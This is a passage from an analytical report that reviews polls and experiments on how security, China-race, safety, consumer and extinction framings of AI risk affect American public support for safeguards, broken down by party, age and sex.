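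But ITIF overstates the evidence when it writes that Blue Rose measured how well this claim moves voters. The slide shows the script as one example beside the pooled results for all the videos. Even a separate result for this script wouldn't show the figure's effect, since a guaranteed job and free health insurance are attractive whatever share of jobs AI eliminates. Blue Rose could measure that effect by testing the script with the figure, with a lower figure from a named forecast, and with no figure.

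The deck also doesn't support ITIF's charge that the poll primed people with talk of an economy "already rigged for the elite" before asking for their views. That phrase comes from the summary slide, which is addressed to readers. The survey question, in which 64% called the system rigged, also offered the opposite view, that things in America are mostly fair. ITIF's charge that some questions posed false choices is stronger. One question made people choose between helping workers who lose their jobs to AI and helping technology companies to innovate, although a government could do both.

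Each video's result combines its real effect with some luck, and with so many videos tested, those at the top of the list are likely to have had more luck than average. A campaign should therefore test the winning video again on new people before buying advertising for it. Luck affects the comparison between topics less, because that comparison averages over many videos, but the videos on each topic may also have differed in quality.

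### What happened with climate change

Researchers have tested security framings of climate change for longer than those of AI risk. In both debates, scientists warn of a large future danger, many people accept the warning without making it a priority, and advocates hope a different framing will win over the rest.

In December 2010, Teresa Myers and colleagues gave 1,127 Americans one of three news articles about climate change, each stressing a different risk: to the environment, public health or national security. They published the results in 2012. The public-health article was the most likely to produce hope and other emotions that go with support for action. The national-security article may have backfired with people who doubted or dismissed climate change, because it made some of them angry.

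This result is a reason to doubt that military language will win over sceptics. A person who thinks a danger is exaggerated may feel manipulated when someone calls it a threat to the country. But the researchers described the backlash only as a possibility, and they measured emotions, which may not affect votes or policy views. Climate change was also already a partisan issue in 2010. Majorities in both parties have told pollsters that AI development is too fast, so fewer people may react with hostility to such messages about AI.

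Thomas Bernauer and Liam McGrath looked at policy support instead. Their two experiments, published in 2016 with 1,675 people in total, compared the usual argument for cutting emissions, that it reduces the risks of climate change, with arguments that it promotes innovation and green jobs, strengthens communities or improves health. None of the alternatives clearly increased support. They concluded that advocates might as well keep the usual argument.

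The health framing therefore did well on measures of emotion but made little difference to policy support, much as the article on AI's everyday risks changed beliefs more than views on regulation. Bernauer and McGrath did not test a security argument, so their result doesn't show that one would fail. But it makes large differences between AI framings seem less likely, at least when the messages recommend the same policy. The best reason to expect larger effects from AI messages is that many people are still learning what AI can do, whereas they have had decades to make up their minds about climate change. The Hugging Face break-in, for example, was news to most people in the Engagious groups.

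### The missing experiment

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested all five AI framings together. Existing studies test one or two at a time, measure different outcomes and use different control groups, so readers cannot rank the five by comparing the published effects.

Two British trials in 2026 compared a wider range of messages. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes a trial that Social Change Lab, a research group that studies social movements, ran in March with 3,467 British adults. Messages about extinction mobilised people less than messages about any other harm tested. This agrees with the MaxDiff result from the United States, and it is stronger evidence because the researchers assigned the messages at random. Social Change Lab's earlier funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, planned eight groups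 per country. If the British trial kept to that plan, each message reached about 430 people, enough to detect a large difference between two messages but not a small one.

The other trial, by the consultancy Teneo, used random assignment to test which arguments about AI shift attitudes in Britain (Van Riel, Cass and Shepherd 2026, *Persuasion with Precision*). British results may not carry over to American messages about China. In the Diffusion survey, for example, the more effective argument was about dependence on American technology, which makes no sense in the United States.

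An American test of all five framings could use the matched messages on mandatory testing set out earlier. It would need seven groups: one for each framing, one that reads the bare warning and one that reads a neutral text about AI. The researchers should ask whether people support testing and how long a delay they would accept for it, then where AI ranks among other issues, and repeat the questions a month later. They should also say in advance which comparisons they care about. Seven groups make 21 possible pairs, so even if none of the messages had any effect, on average about one pair would show a "significant" difference by chance.

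## Which policies a security message wins support for

In a hypothetical test, a message about terrorists and one about a hostile army each raise the share of people who say AI worries them by 8 points. The terrorist message also raises support for mandatory testing by 6 points, while the army message leaves support for testing unchanged but raises support for military AI by 6 points. A tester who asked only about worry would rate the two messages as equally good.

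General questions about regulation have the same problem. In a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 65% of Americans said the government had done too little to regulate AI, but some of them may have wanted safety tests and others a ban on selling chips to China. The RAND survey on American leadership in AI didn't ask about any particular policy either.

Scholars of international relations use the term "securitisation" for persuading an audience that an issue is a matter of survival. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* explains that a speaker who succeeds gains the legitimacy to take extraordinary measures. Those measures could be an emergency shutdown of AI models or a crash programme to build AI weapons.

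Which of these policies people favour may depend on whom they want to protect, and the message "AI threatens our security" could refer to either the nation or humanity. *Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay opposing the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's call to beat China to superintelligence, applies the scholar Nathan Sears's distinction between the two. Leaders who set out to defend the nation tend to choose military force and deterrence, while those who set out to defend humanity have more reason to choose cooperation and restraint.

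### Fear of AI and support for military AI

In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) predicted that people who fear AI would want to keep it away from the army. They preregistered this prediction, meaning that they recorded it before collecting any data. In January 2026 the polling firm Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people for them, 1,000 in each of nine countries: the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Taiwan, Finland, France, Germany, Italy and Spain.

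Respondents used a scale from 1 to 7 to rate how appropriate they found six military uses of AI. The uses ranged from spotting supply routes in satellite images to running a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. Respondents also rated four risks of AI: unemployment, loss of control over people's lives, manipulation of voters and existential threats to humanity.

People who saw more risk were more supportive of military AI. Each extra point of perceived risk was associated with 0.10 points more support (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.12), so people with the highest possible risk score would be only 0.6 points more supportive than people with the lowest. When the predictors were standardised to make them comparable, the association with support was 0.13 for perceived risks and 0.63 for perceived benefits.

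This correlation doesn't show that frightening people would make them support military AI. It also compares people with similar views on other matters in the model, such as the benefits of AI and the use of military force. The risk score includes unemployment and manipulated elections, so it measures general worry about AI rather than fear of an attack.

Jungherr and colleagues suggest two explanations. People who think AI is dangerous may want their own country to have it because rivals will. Alternatively, people who give high risk ratings may just think AI is important, whether its effects are good or bad. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations, but one result counts against rivalry with China as the reason. Trust in China had no clear association with support for military AI in any of the nine countries, including the United States. Distrust of Russia, however, was associated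 with more support in Finland, Germany, Italy and Spain.

Another possible explanation is that some people pick high numbers whatever the question. This would also fit the finding that people with more confidence in international rules were more supportive of military AI, when the researchers had expected the opposite. But it can't fully explain the results, because people who gave high ratings to moral objections to autonomous weapons were not more supportive overall.

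Respondents also distinguished between military uses. The system that kills without human intervention was the least popular in every country surveyed. A tester who asks only about "military AI" in general would miss these differences.

### What news about rivals changes

An experiment gives better evidence of cause. In *AI on the Battlefield* (2025), DiGiuseppe, Paula and Rommel surveyed 2,500 Americans and found that information that other countries were already developing lethal autonomous weapons raised support for these weapons. Michael Horowitz similarly concluded in Duck of Minerva's *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (2016) that support rises when a speaker presents the weapons as more necessary.

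DiGiuseppe and his co-authors conclude that concern for security can override opposition to taboo weapons. But learning that other countries were developing the weapons raised support whether those countries were rivals or allies, and an ally's weapons pose little threat. Some people may instead have concluded that the weapons were becoming normal, or that a ban had no chance.

Competition from other countries did not affect support for global cooperation to limit AI on the battlefield. Similarly, in the 2018 arms-race experiment by the Center for the Governance of AI, no article clearly changed support for cooperating with China. So a message about rivals may increase support for weapons without reducing support for a treaty, and a campaigner who measured only support for the treaty would miss that effect.

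### Safety, innovation and who makes the rules

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports a conjoint experiment on what people want from regulation. In a conjoint experiment, people choose between invented proposals whose features vary at random. In December 2025, 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States each compared nine pairs of proposals. Three pairs were about AI in the workplace, three about policing and three about warfare.

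Each proposal would strengthen either "people's safety against AI harms" or "technological innovation in AI". Government authorities or technology firms would develop the rules, which would apply nationally or internationally. The table shows, in percentage points, how much each feature changed the chance that people chose a proposal.

| Feature | All countries and topics | All countries, warfare only | United States, all topics |
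|---|---|---|---|
| Safety rather than innovation | +12.5 | +13.7 | +16.8 |
| Governments rather than firms | +2.9 | +3.4 | +2.8 |
| International rather than national rules | +2.9 | +5.0 | +0.4, not significant |

The 12.5 points make the preference for safety look smaller than it was. In three sevenths of the pairs, both proposals had the same purpose, so nobody could choose between safety and innovation. In the other four sevenths, the share who chose safety was about

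0.5 + (0.125 / 2) / (4 / 7) ≈ 0.61,

or 61%. The same calculation gives 65% for the United States, close to the 67% who chose safety measures in the Iowa and Ohio polls.

Lundgren and Tallberg slightly overstate their finding when they write that the preference for safety holds across countries. The estimates for China (1.3 points) and India (3.0 points) were small enough that they could be due to chance.

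Political leaning made little difference. The researchers expected people on the left to prefer government rules more strongly than people on the right, but the gap was modest, and the two sides hardly differed on safety or international rules. This doesn't show that Republicans and Democrats agree, because the researchers measured leaning with three economic questions, such as whether incomes should be more equal, and combined the results from all seven countries.

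Social position mattered more. People with high education, high income and a professional or managerial job had an 8.5-point weaker preference for safety than people with none of these, and an 8.6-point stronger preference for governments over firms. The comparison was exploratory, and few of these professionals would have been policymakers.

The questions on warfare come closest to a security message. Before answering them, people read that AI weapons could bring battlefield advantages but also raised concerns about arms races and human responsibility. They still favored safety over innovation by at least as much as they did in the questions on the workplace and policing. But "innovation" is a weak stand-in for military superiority, and none of the proposals had a stated cost. Americans showed no clear preference for international rules even on warfare, so the five-point figure is a poor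 guide to American support for a treaty.

People who saw AI as a risk preferred safety over innovation by a wider margin. In the nine-country survey, people who saw more risk were also more supportive of military AI. These findings are compatible, since someone can want both strict rules for companies and advanced weapons for the army. A security message could strengthen either preference or both.

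### A pre-emptive strike on China

Some small online experiments tested a much more dramatic message. Participants imagined being the US president and learning that China had an AI system that was rapidly improving itself and would soon control the country's military. Their advisers unanimously recommended an immediate strike.

The first experiment had 42 participants from an online community that discusses AI risk, and about half of them read the scenario. Of these, 38% (about eight people) authorised the strike. Readers also thought cooperation between the United States and China in the next 100 years was more likely than the control group did. For example, they put the chance of a mutual pause in AI development at 19%, compared with 13%. These forecasts don't measure whether readers wanted the two countries to cooperate.

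Two later experiments recruited 39 and 40 people in the United States and asked about their own attitudes. One used the strike scenario, and the other questioned people about whom they would trust with sole control of a superintelligent AI, until most concluded they would trust nobody. Neither noticeably changed support for cooperation. Support had little room to rise, because people already rated the statement that a joint international project would be better than a competitive race at an average of 5.6 to 6.1 out of 7.

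In the American test of the strike scenario, 90% of conservatives and 20% of liberals authorised the attack, but the two groups had similar attitudes to cooperation. The experiments are suggestive at most, because with 40 participants in total, each percentage must come from a very small group, and the advisers' unanimous recommendation pushed people towards authorising the attack. They are worth repeating with a few thousand people because the pattern resembles the one in *AI on the Battlefield*, where support for weapons rose and support for cooperation stayed the same.

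### Does security language help or harm regulation?

Advocates of security language argue that it reaches people who dismiss talk of extinction or distrust regulators. Officials and conservatives take threats to the country seriously, and the government already has tools for dealing with them. These security powers can restrain American companies, as when export controls led Anthropic to suspend two models in June 2026. Worry about China can also lead people to favour restraint, as it did among the conservative men in the Engagious focus groups who supported a binding treaty.

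This argument works only if the message makes the danger credible to listeners, they respond by wanting safeguards, and officials act on that wish. *Do External Threats Increase Bipartisanship in the United States* reports an experiment in which messages about the threat from China moved the foreign-policy preferences of Democrats and Republicans in parallel, whoever delivered them. This suggests that a security message about AI need not divide the parties, but it could move both towards supporting weapons. No published experiment appears to have given conservatives a national-security warning about AI and compared their support for mandatory testing with that of a control group. The central step, from warning to support for safeguards, therefore remains untested, as does the effect on officials' decisions.

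Critics reply that security language provides the best argument against regulation. Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. In his account, the belief assumes that a technological lead will last, that removing rules speeds up innovation, and that the extra speed makes the country safer overall. He disputes all three assumptions. On the first, he notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, so a country that dropped its rules would get only a brief advantage.

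Opponents of regulation use the race argument. Transformer reports that a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz campaigned against SB 1047, warning that it would "let China take the lead on AI". The 2024 California bill would have required safety tests for powerful models. According to Lawfare, the head of a technology trade group also cited the race to defend a proposed ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI. *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* (Capelouto, 2026) reports that China has become an all-purpose argument against slowing down.

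It is harder to tell whether the argument persuades officials. Responsible Statecraft reports that Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the firm, says policymakers who favour regulation start talking about beating China once he brings the country up. But Andreessen opposes regulation and is describing his own success, and his account doesn't show how those policymakers later voted. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, but the bill's opponents had made many other arguments, so the veto doesn't show that the China argument worked.

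Researchers have tested part of the critics' case on the public. The experiment on autonomous weapons showed that news about other countries can raise support for building such weapons. The New Majority poll found less support for limits on AI after people considered a Chinese lead, but it had no control group. Neither test shows that officials weakened a rule because of the race argument.

*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that talk of extinction, like talk of an arms race, has lowered safety standards and sped up military adoption. If this is right, campaigners can't avoid the problem by warning about extinction instead of security. But this paper too makes an argument about policy and doesn't compare audiences who heard different messages.

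The two sides disagree less than they appear to, because Abiri also argues for regulation on security grounds. He warns that deregulation would make cyberattacks and biological weapons more likely and leave governments unable to control advanced AI. He objects to the race, and a campaigner could agree with him and still say that safety tests help keep biological weapons away from terrorists.

A warning about terrorists might make people think of the race with China even if it never mentions China. To test this, researchers could give one group a warning about terrorists, another the same warning with a sentence about China, and a third a neutral text about AI. Everyone would then write down what the government should do, before seeing any list of policies. If people who read only about terrorists often wrote about beating China, even a careful security message would carry the risk that critics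 describe. Until someone runs this test, the more cautious choice is to name the safeguard and leave China out.

People use the argument that America must win the AI race to support different, sometimes conflicting, policies. Transformer reports that Anthropic wants tighter controls on chip exports to keep China behind, while the chipmaker Nvidia says America wins by sharing its technology with the world. An interviewee told ArcaMax, a news site, that the race narrative is "used to unlock" policies as different as overriding state laws and restricting exports.

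### Outcomes to measure

A good test would measure support for safeguards and for the policies that a security message might promote instead. Some existing surveys could serve as examples. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) uses a 2023 survey of 1,099 Americans that covered both slowing AI development and banning certain advanced systems. American Compass, a conservative think tank, surveyed 1,000 people about AI and China in May 2026.

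The questions below are illustrations, and each includes a cost.

| Outcome | Possible question | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory testing | Should the government have to test the most powerful AI models before release, even if this delays American models by six months? | People may want tests for foreign models only, so the question should mention American ones. |
| Incident reporting | Should AI companies have to report dangerous failures publicly, even if this reveals weaknesses to competitors? | A security message may raise support for secret reports to the government but not for public ones. |
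| Export controls | Should the United States stop selling advanced AI chips to China, even if American companies lose sales? | Support may come from a wish to win the race. A separate question should cover foreign access to American models. |
| International agreement | Should the United States and China accept the same limits on powerful AI, with inspections in both countries? | Support for a treaty on American terms doesn't show support for equal limits. |
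| Slowdown | Should American companies develop powerful AI more slowly, even if Chinese companies do not? | Many people may support a slowdown only if China joins it, so half the sample could get that version. |
| Military spending | Should the government spend more on military AI, even if this means higher taxes? | Analysing satellite images and killing without human approval need separate questions. |

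## Comparing results by party, age and sex

In June 2026, 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats told Pew Research Center that it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI. These figures measure what people in each party already think, so they don't show that a message about China would persuade more Republicans than Democrats. Such a message could move both groups equally from different starting points.

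### Levels and effects

Suppose that an experiment on a security message produces these results:

| Support for mandatory testing (hypothetical) | No message | Security message |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 50% | 58% |
| Democrats | 70% | 78% |

Among people who saw the message, support is 20 points higher in the Democratic group. A pollster without a control group might decide that the message appeals mainly to Democrats. But Democrats were also 20 points ahead without it, and it moved each party by 8 points. The difference between the two effects is

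(58 − 50) − (78 − 70) = 0.

It is just as easy to miss a real difference between the parties in a message's effect. If the message had raised Republican support from 50% to 70% and left Democratic support at 70%, a pollster would have found equal support in both parties, even though the message had persuaded only Republicans.

Whether two effects are equal also depends on how you measure them. In the table, the message raised support for testing by 8 percentage points in both parties, but that was a net 16% of the Republicans who didn't already support it (8 of every 50) and 27% of such Democrats (8 of every 30). The point change is more useful to a campaigner who needs votes, and the share of non-supporters persuaded to someone who wants to know which party's doubters are easier to persuade.

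Public opinion on data centres recently moved in a similar way. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares surveys of about 1,300 adults from February–March and June–July 2026; 1,241 people took both. Opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 57% to 69% among Democrats and from 39% to 54% among Republicans. The increases were similar, and the three-point difference between them could easily be chance. Comparing effects by party takes a much larger sample than measuring an overall effect. The surveys also don't show what changed people's minds, because respondents weren't assigned messages.

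### Where the parties start

Pew surveyed 3,488 adults for its June poll and counted independents who lean towards a party as members of that party. The 20-point gap on American leadership is large, but most people in both parties called the goal at least "somewhat" important (86% of Republicans and 69% of Democrats).

Democrats were also more likely than Republicans to think China was already ahead in AI (43% against 30%), so complacency about China doesn't seem to explain why the parties disagree about leadership. Telling Democrats that America is falling behind would repeat something many of them already believe, without explaining why it matters.

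The party gap reverses on safeguards, which majorities of both parties usually favour. *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Agsten and Bruine de Bruin, 2026) reports a University of Southern California survey of 2,980 people in October. In the same month, Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 66% of Americans wanted more regulation, up six points since December 2025. Fox News (2026) gives party figures for its May question on whether regulation should put the public interest or innovation first. The clearest party figures on existential risk come from an older University of Massachusetts Amherst poll, which Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues (2025) describe in *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*.

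| View | Source and date of poll | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. leadership in AI is extremely or very important | Pew Research Center, June 2026 | 54% | 34% |
| The government does too little to regulate AI | Agsten and Bruine de Bruin, October 2026 | 68% | 86% |
| AI needs more regulation | Navigator Research, October 2026 | 61% | 74% |
| The most advanced models need a formal review before wide release | Star-Telegram, June 2026 | 64% | 76% |
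| AI will threaten the future of humanity | Eichen and colleagues, April 2025 | 53% | 60% |
| Regulation should put the public interest first | Fox News, May 2026 | 77% | 83% |

In Eichen and colleagues' poll, 66% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans supported strict regulation, so their conclusion that the parties are "of one mind" on regulation slightly overstates the agreement. They found no significant effect of party after adjusting for other characteristics, including ideology. But since most liberals are Democrats and most conservatives are Republicans, adjusting for ideology removes much of the difference between the parties.

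The choice of safeguard can matter more than the choice of danger. In the Fox poll, about six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other countries, while about six in ten Republicans wanted it to act independently. That gap of roughly 20 points is more than three times the gap on putting the public interest first. A campaigner asking for a treaty would start with much less Republican support than one asking for domestic tests, unless the treaty sounded like an American victory, as it did in the ARI poll.

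Figures for independents warrant more caution than the others. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reported that 72% of independents thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. The centre's later publication gives 61% for the same survey, probably because it also counts people who named no party. The figures for the two parties are unchanged. The later version includes only 162 independents, so the margin of error for them is about 10 points either way.

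### Republicans and the race with China

In Politico's September 2026 poll, 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. The poll also asked whether slowing down was acceptable if the country might fall behind. Goddard reports that respondents split on this, with Trump voters particularly likely to prioritize keeping the lead. If half of all respondents accepted a slowdown, at least 13% (63 − 50) saw the danger and still didn't accept one. Another warning about extinction would probably do little to persuade these people. They may need to hear how safeguards could work without letting China take the lead.

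In an earlier Politico poll, Trump voters' views on AI safeguards differed by whether they identified with his MAGA movement. Politico's *Job losses, China threats split GOP on Trump's AI agenda*, from May 2026, reports that 54% of non-MAGA Trump voters put safe and well-regulated AI first, even if China developed faster. MAGA voters split 42% to 42% between that option and developing AI as quickly as possible to beat China, with fewer safeguards.

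Even so, only 13% of Trump voters said the federal government should leave AI to the market, while about three in four wanted strict regulation or broad principles for companies to work out. MAGA voters were also more likely than other Trump voters to say the administration had done enough to keep the United States ahead (55% against 43%). Many people in both groups support regulation, but a message that ignores China leaves out a concern that divides them.

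Other polls found little sign that mentioning China separates the parties. Napolitan News Service (2026) asked 1,000 registered voters in March which was the bigger risk, letting companies develop AI with limited regulation or imposing strict rules that might let countries like China take the lead. Limited regulation was the bigger risk to 48% of Republicans and 42% of Democrats. The six-point gap may be due to chance, but Pew's question would suggest a large gap in the opposite direction. In Fox's December 2025 poll, majorities "across the board" chose caution over a lead on China (Balara, 2025).

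The Napolitan result may be due to the question's wording, which described the danger as something companies would cause and so gave Republicans who dislike technology firms a reason to choose regulation. Pew asked only about leadership, so respondents did not have to weigh it against anything else.

Navigator Research's *Views of AI and data centers* tested two replies to the argument that building data centres boosts the economy and keeps America competitive with China. A reply that accepted more building but asked for protection for consumers and the environment had a net score of +44, compared with +4 for one that called for slowing or stopping construction. The replies concerned data centres and the scores cover the whole sample, so campaigners would need to test both kinds of reply on Republicans before using them to defend AI safety rules.

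### Age and sex

Age divides people on American leadership more than party does. In the Pew poll, 56% of people aged 65 and over called it extremely or very important, compared with 26% of those under 30. Older people are more likely to be Republicans, so the age and party gaps overlap and shouldn't be added together. Part of the difference between parties may be a difference between generations.

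Age makes little difference to views on regulation. In Annenberg's summer survey, 74% of people under 30 and 70% of those aged 65 and over said the government had done too little. In the Southern California survey, older generations were slightly more likely to say so, at 79% compared with 74% of Gen Z and Millennials. A campaigner who wants safeguards can probably make the same request of both age groups, even if a message about the race would appeal to them very differently.

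But younger people are more pessimistic about AI. In the Annenberg survey, 47% of people under 30 expected AI to have a negative effect on the country over the next ten years, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. Ortutay and Sanders report that people under 30 were also more concerned than those aged 60 and over about how fast AI is developing. This may help explain why young adults were less dismissive of existential-risk messages in the MaxDiff test.

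Men and women differ less than age groups do on American leadership, but they differ on several questions. Half of men and 36% of women told Pew that American leadership was extremely or very important. Yet women were more likely than men to think that China was ahead (41% against 31%), and Democrats showed the same pattern. In Navigator's October survey, 45% of women were more anxious than hopeful about AI and 21% were more hopeful than anxious. Men were almost evenly split (34% anxious and 35% hopeful).

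Parenthood doesn't appear to explain women's anxiety about AI. Among mothers, 46% were more anxious and 21% more hopeful, almost the same as among women overall. Fathers were, if anything, a little more hopeful than other men. Messages about children may still work well with mothers, as they did with women generally in the MaxDiff test.

If men use AI more than women do, that may explain part of the gap between the sexes. Frequent users were more hopeful than anxious (40% to 26%), while 58% of people who rarely or never used AI were more anxious. But 62% of frequent users wanted more regulation, close to the national figure. People can want rules for AI without being anxious about it, so a message that reduces anxiety won't necessarily reduce support for safeguards.

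### Government, companies and the definition of the problem

Distrust of government may not fully explain why Republicans are less keen on regulation. In March 2025, 54% of Republicans trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with 36% of Democrats (Anderson and Bishop, 2025, *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*). The pattern reversed for the European Union, which 54% of Democrats and a third of Republicans trusted. President Trump had been back in office for about two months, so Republicans may have been judging their own president, and the figures for the United States could look quite different under a Democratic one.

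Which regulator a message names may therefore change how each party responds to it, even if the rest of the message is identical. When Navigator let people pick the three bodies they most trusted to regulate AI, 48% chose independent experts, 33% a new federal agency and 21% an international organisation such as one run by the United Nations. Testers comparing framings should name the same regulator in every version, because otherwise they could mistake a dislike of bureaucrats for a dislike of the warning.

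Distrust of technology companies is a more promising theme for reaching both parties. In the Southern California survey, 71% of Americans did not trust big technology companies at all to act in society's interest on data centres, compared with 59% for the national government. Most Republicans distrusted the companies too. The Institute for Family Studies' *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism* found that Trump voters in Republican states were more likely to support candidates who protected children from AI harms.

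Distrust of AI companies may be becoming less bipartisan. The Washington Times (2026) reports that Republicans and Democrats had similar views of AI companies in the 2024 Axios Harris poll of company reputations, but that by 2026 Democrats had become much more negative and Republicans more positive. Attacks on AI companies could therefore become a Democratic message, even if they now appeal to people in both parties.

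Party differences on AI have changed quickly. The share of Democrats who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 31% in 2021 to 51% in June 2025, while the Republican share fell from 59% in 2023 to 50%. A message tested in 2023 dates from a time when Republicans were more worried than Democrats.

How politicians define the problem may influence whether the parties divide over it. *How new issues become polarized*, a study of AI policymaking in U.S. states, found that cooperation between the parties narrowed as AI became tied to issues already associated with one party. Lobbying also became more coordinated, and legislators moved from early agreements to disputes over tougher rules. Presenting AI as part of an existing party fight over unions or China might win a campaign votes now but make safeguards harder to pass later.

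Beliefs about the economy already follow party lines to some extent. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes a survey of about 6,000 adults in the United States and Canada. People who saw AI as a threat tended to favour policies that would delay or stop job losses, while optimists preferred to help workers adapt, for example by paying for retraining. The researchers warn that politicians could exploit these differences. The survey shows a correlation between these beliefs and party preferences, but not that either caused the other. A warning about jobs might therefore worry people in both parties and still lead them to support different policies.

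### Did Republicans follow Trump?

Voters often take cues from their own party's leaders on issues that already divide the parties. *More voters sour on Trump's defiant populism* (Zapler, 2026) reports that on 14 September 2026 Trump dismissed industry leaders' warnings about AI as a "HOAX". If Republicans had taken this cue, their support for AI safety should have fallen.

*Trump and AI* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely voters, found little partisan divide over AI safety. Overall, 76% put safety ahead of innovation, including 80% of Democrats, 77% of independents and 73% of Republicans. While 77% of Republicans approved of Trump's performance as president, only 40% approved of his AI policy, and 42% were unsure about it.

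Many Republicans may not have known what Trump wanted. In the same poll, 42% of Republicans thought he cared most about innovation, 28% thought he cared most about safety, and 30% weren't sure. People can't follow a cue they haven't noticed, so the result doesn't show that Republicans would ignore Trump if he campaigned against safeguards for months.

Later polls found similar results. In October, 68% of Republicans told the Southern California researchers that the government did too little to regulate AI, compared with 58% in Annenberg's survey from June and July. The two surveys used different samples, so the rise may not be real, but there is no sign that Republican support for more regulation collapsed. Navigator found that the share of all Americans who placed AI among their top five issues rose from 16% in September to 21% in October, still far below the cost of living at 61%.

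None of these polls had a control group, so they can't isolate Trump's effect on Republicans' views. Republicans might have become even more supportive of regulation if he had said nothing, or news about AI might have offset his influence. Trump softened his tone later in the autumn, but no published poll appears to have tested whether that changed Republicans' views.

Polls about data centres don't establish whether Republicans followed Trump. Stan (2026), in *Trump's AI Force, and the hoax claim that fails*, put Republican opposition at 47% that week, below Annenberg's 54% in the summer. A change of pollster or question could also explain the seven-point difference. In the University of Massachusetts poll that Zapler cites, Republicans still rejected local data centres by three to one.

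### The same message from another speaker

Naming a politician in a survey question can bring out party loyalties more than asking only about policy. In Annenberg's winter survey, Democrats were 24 points more likely than Republicans to say that the government had done too little to regulate AI. But 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said Kamala Harris would have handled AI regulation better than Trump, a gap of 65 points. This was the smallest gap among the eight issues tested. People judge a politician on much more than AI policy, so the comparison doesn't measure how an endorsement would change support for a law.

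Voters can support AI safeguards even when they dislike the politician in charge of them. *Voters Overwhelmingly Support White House Draft Executive Order to Protect Americans* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that in May 2026, before Trump's "hoax" remark, majorities of both Democrats and Republicans supported executive action by him to vet AI models for safety. In the poll, which YouGov ran with the Institute for Family Studies, 82% of voters wanted the White House to vet models and 4% were opposed.

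Neither party has a secure enough lead on AI to be the natural choice of speaker. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports a New York Times/Siena poll, published on 15 September, in which Republicans led by 42% to 40%. Two weeks later, Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) had Democrats ahead by 42% to 29%. Trump's remark may have contributed to the difference, but the polls also handled undecided voters differently. Quinnipiac recorded 13% who volunteered that there was no difference between the parties, and AP-NORC, which let people say that neither could be trusted, found the parties almost level. Ortutay and Sanders report that even among party members, only about half thought their own party would do better on AI.

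The national figures average over large differences by age and sex. In the Siena poll, Republicans led by 15 points among voters aged 45 to 64 but trailed by 32 among those under 30. They led by 14 among men and trailed by 6 among women. A Republican senator might therefore be a good messenger for a middle-aged audience but a poor one for students, whatever the message.

Few experiments have tested how the speaker affects people's responses to messages about AI. *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) told some Americans that Democratic candidates had used AI deceptively and others that Republican candidates had. It tested whether people discount bad news about their own party, and measured support for regulation and for an immediate ban on powerful AI. But reading about a party's misconduct is different from hearing its leader warn that AI is dangerous or dismiss the danger.

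*Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization* (Wang, 2026) describes a registered experiment on a related question, whether reminding people of an identity changes their response to AI. Participants think about an economic or cultural group they belong to, then give their views on AI policies and divide $100 among organisations. With only 600 to 800 participants, the experiment will detect only large differences between identity groups.

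Toscano and Stone could extend their survey to test the effect of the speaker directly. Half of a new sample could see Senator Josh Hawley's warning with his name and party, and the other half without them. If naming him raised agreement among Republicans and lowered it among Democrats, campaigners would know to choose speakers separately for each audience. If it made no difference, they could spend less effort on choosing speakers and more on wording.

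### Evidence for each audience

The table below shows the strongest kind of evidence for each framing and audience. "Ranking" refers to the MaxDiff test by Trippenbach and colleagues, and "poll" refers to questions that measured existing views. None of the 25 cells is marked "experimental", because no large published experiment appears to have reported the effects of these framings separately for these groups. The table leaves out general questions about regulation because they don't present AI as any particular kind of danger.

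| Framing | Republicans | Democrats | Independents | Older people | Younger people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National security | Ranking: weapons messages did relatively well with Trump voters | Poll: 75% preferred a careful approach that would keep AI from terrorists and adversaries (2024) | No evidence | Ranking: weapons messages did relatively well | Ranking: weapons messages did less well than with the oldest people |
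| China competition | Poll: 54% rate U.S. leadership highly | Poll: 34% rate U.S. leadership highly | Poll: a majority chose caution over a lead on China | Poll: 56% of those 65 and over rate U.S. leadership highly | Poll: 26% of those under 30 rate U.S. leadership highly |
| Public safety | Poll: 64% support a formal review of advanced models | Poll: 76% support a review | Poll: 63% support a review | No evidence | No evidence |
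| Consumer protection | Poll: 57% expect AI to harm children's safety online | Poll: 66% expect this harm | Poll: 56% expect this harm | Ranking: messages about children did well | Poll: 66% of those under 30 expect harm to children's safety online |
| Existential risk | Poll: 53% believe AI will threaten humanity's future | Poll: 60% believe this | No evidence | Ranking: did less well than with people aged 18–24 | Ranking: fourth of six themes among people aged 18–24 |

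## Testing messages on officials and defence professionals

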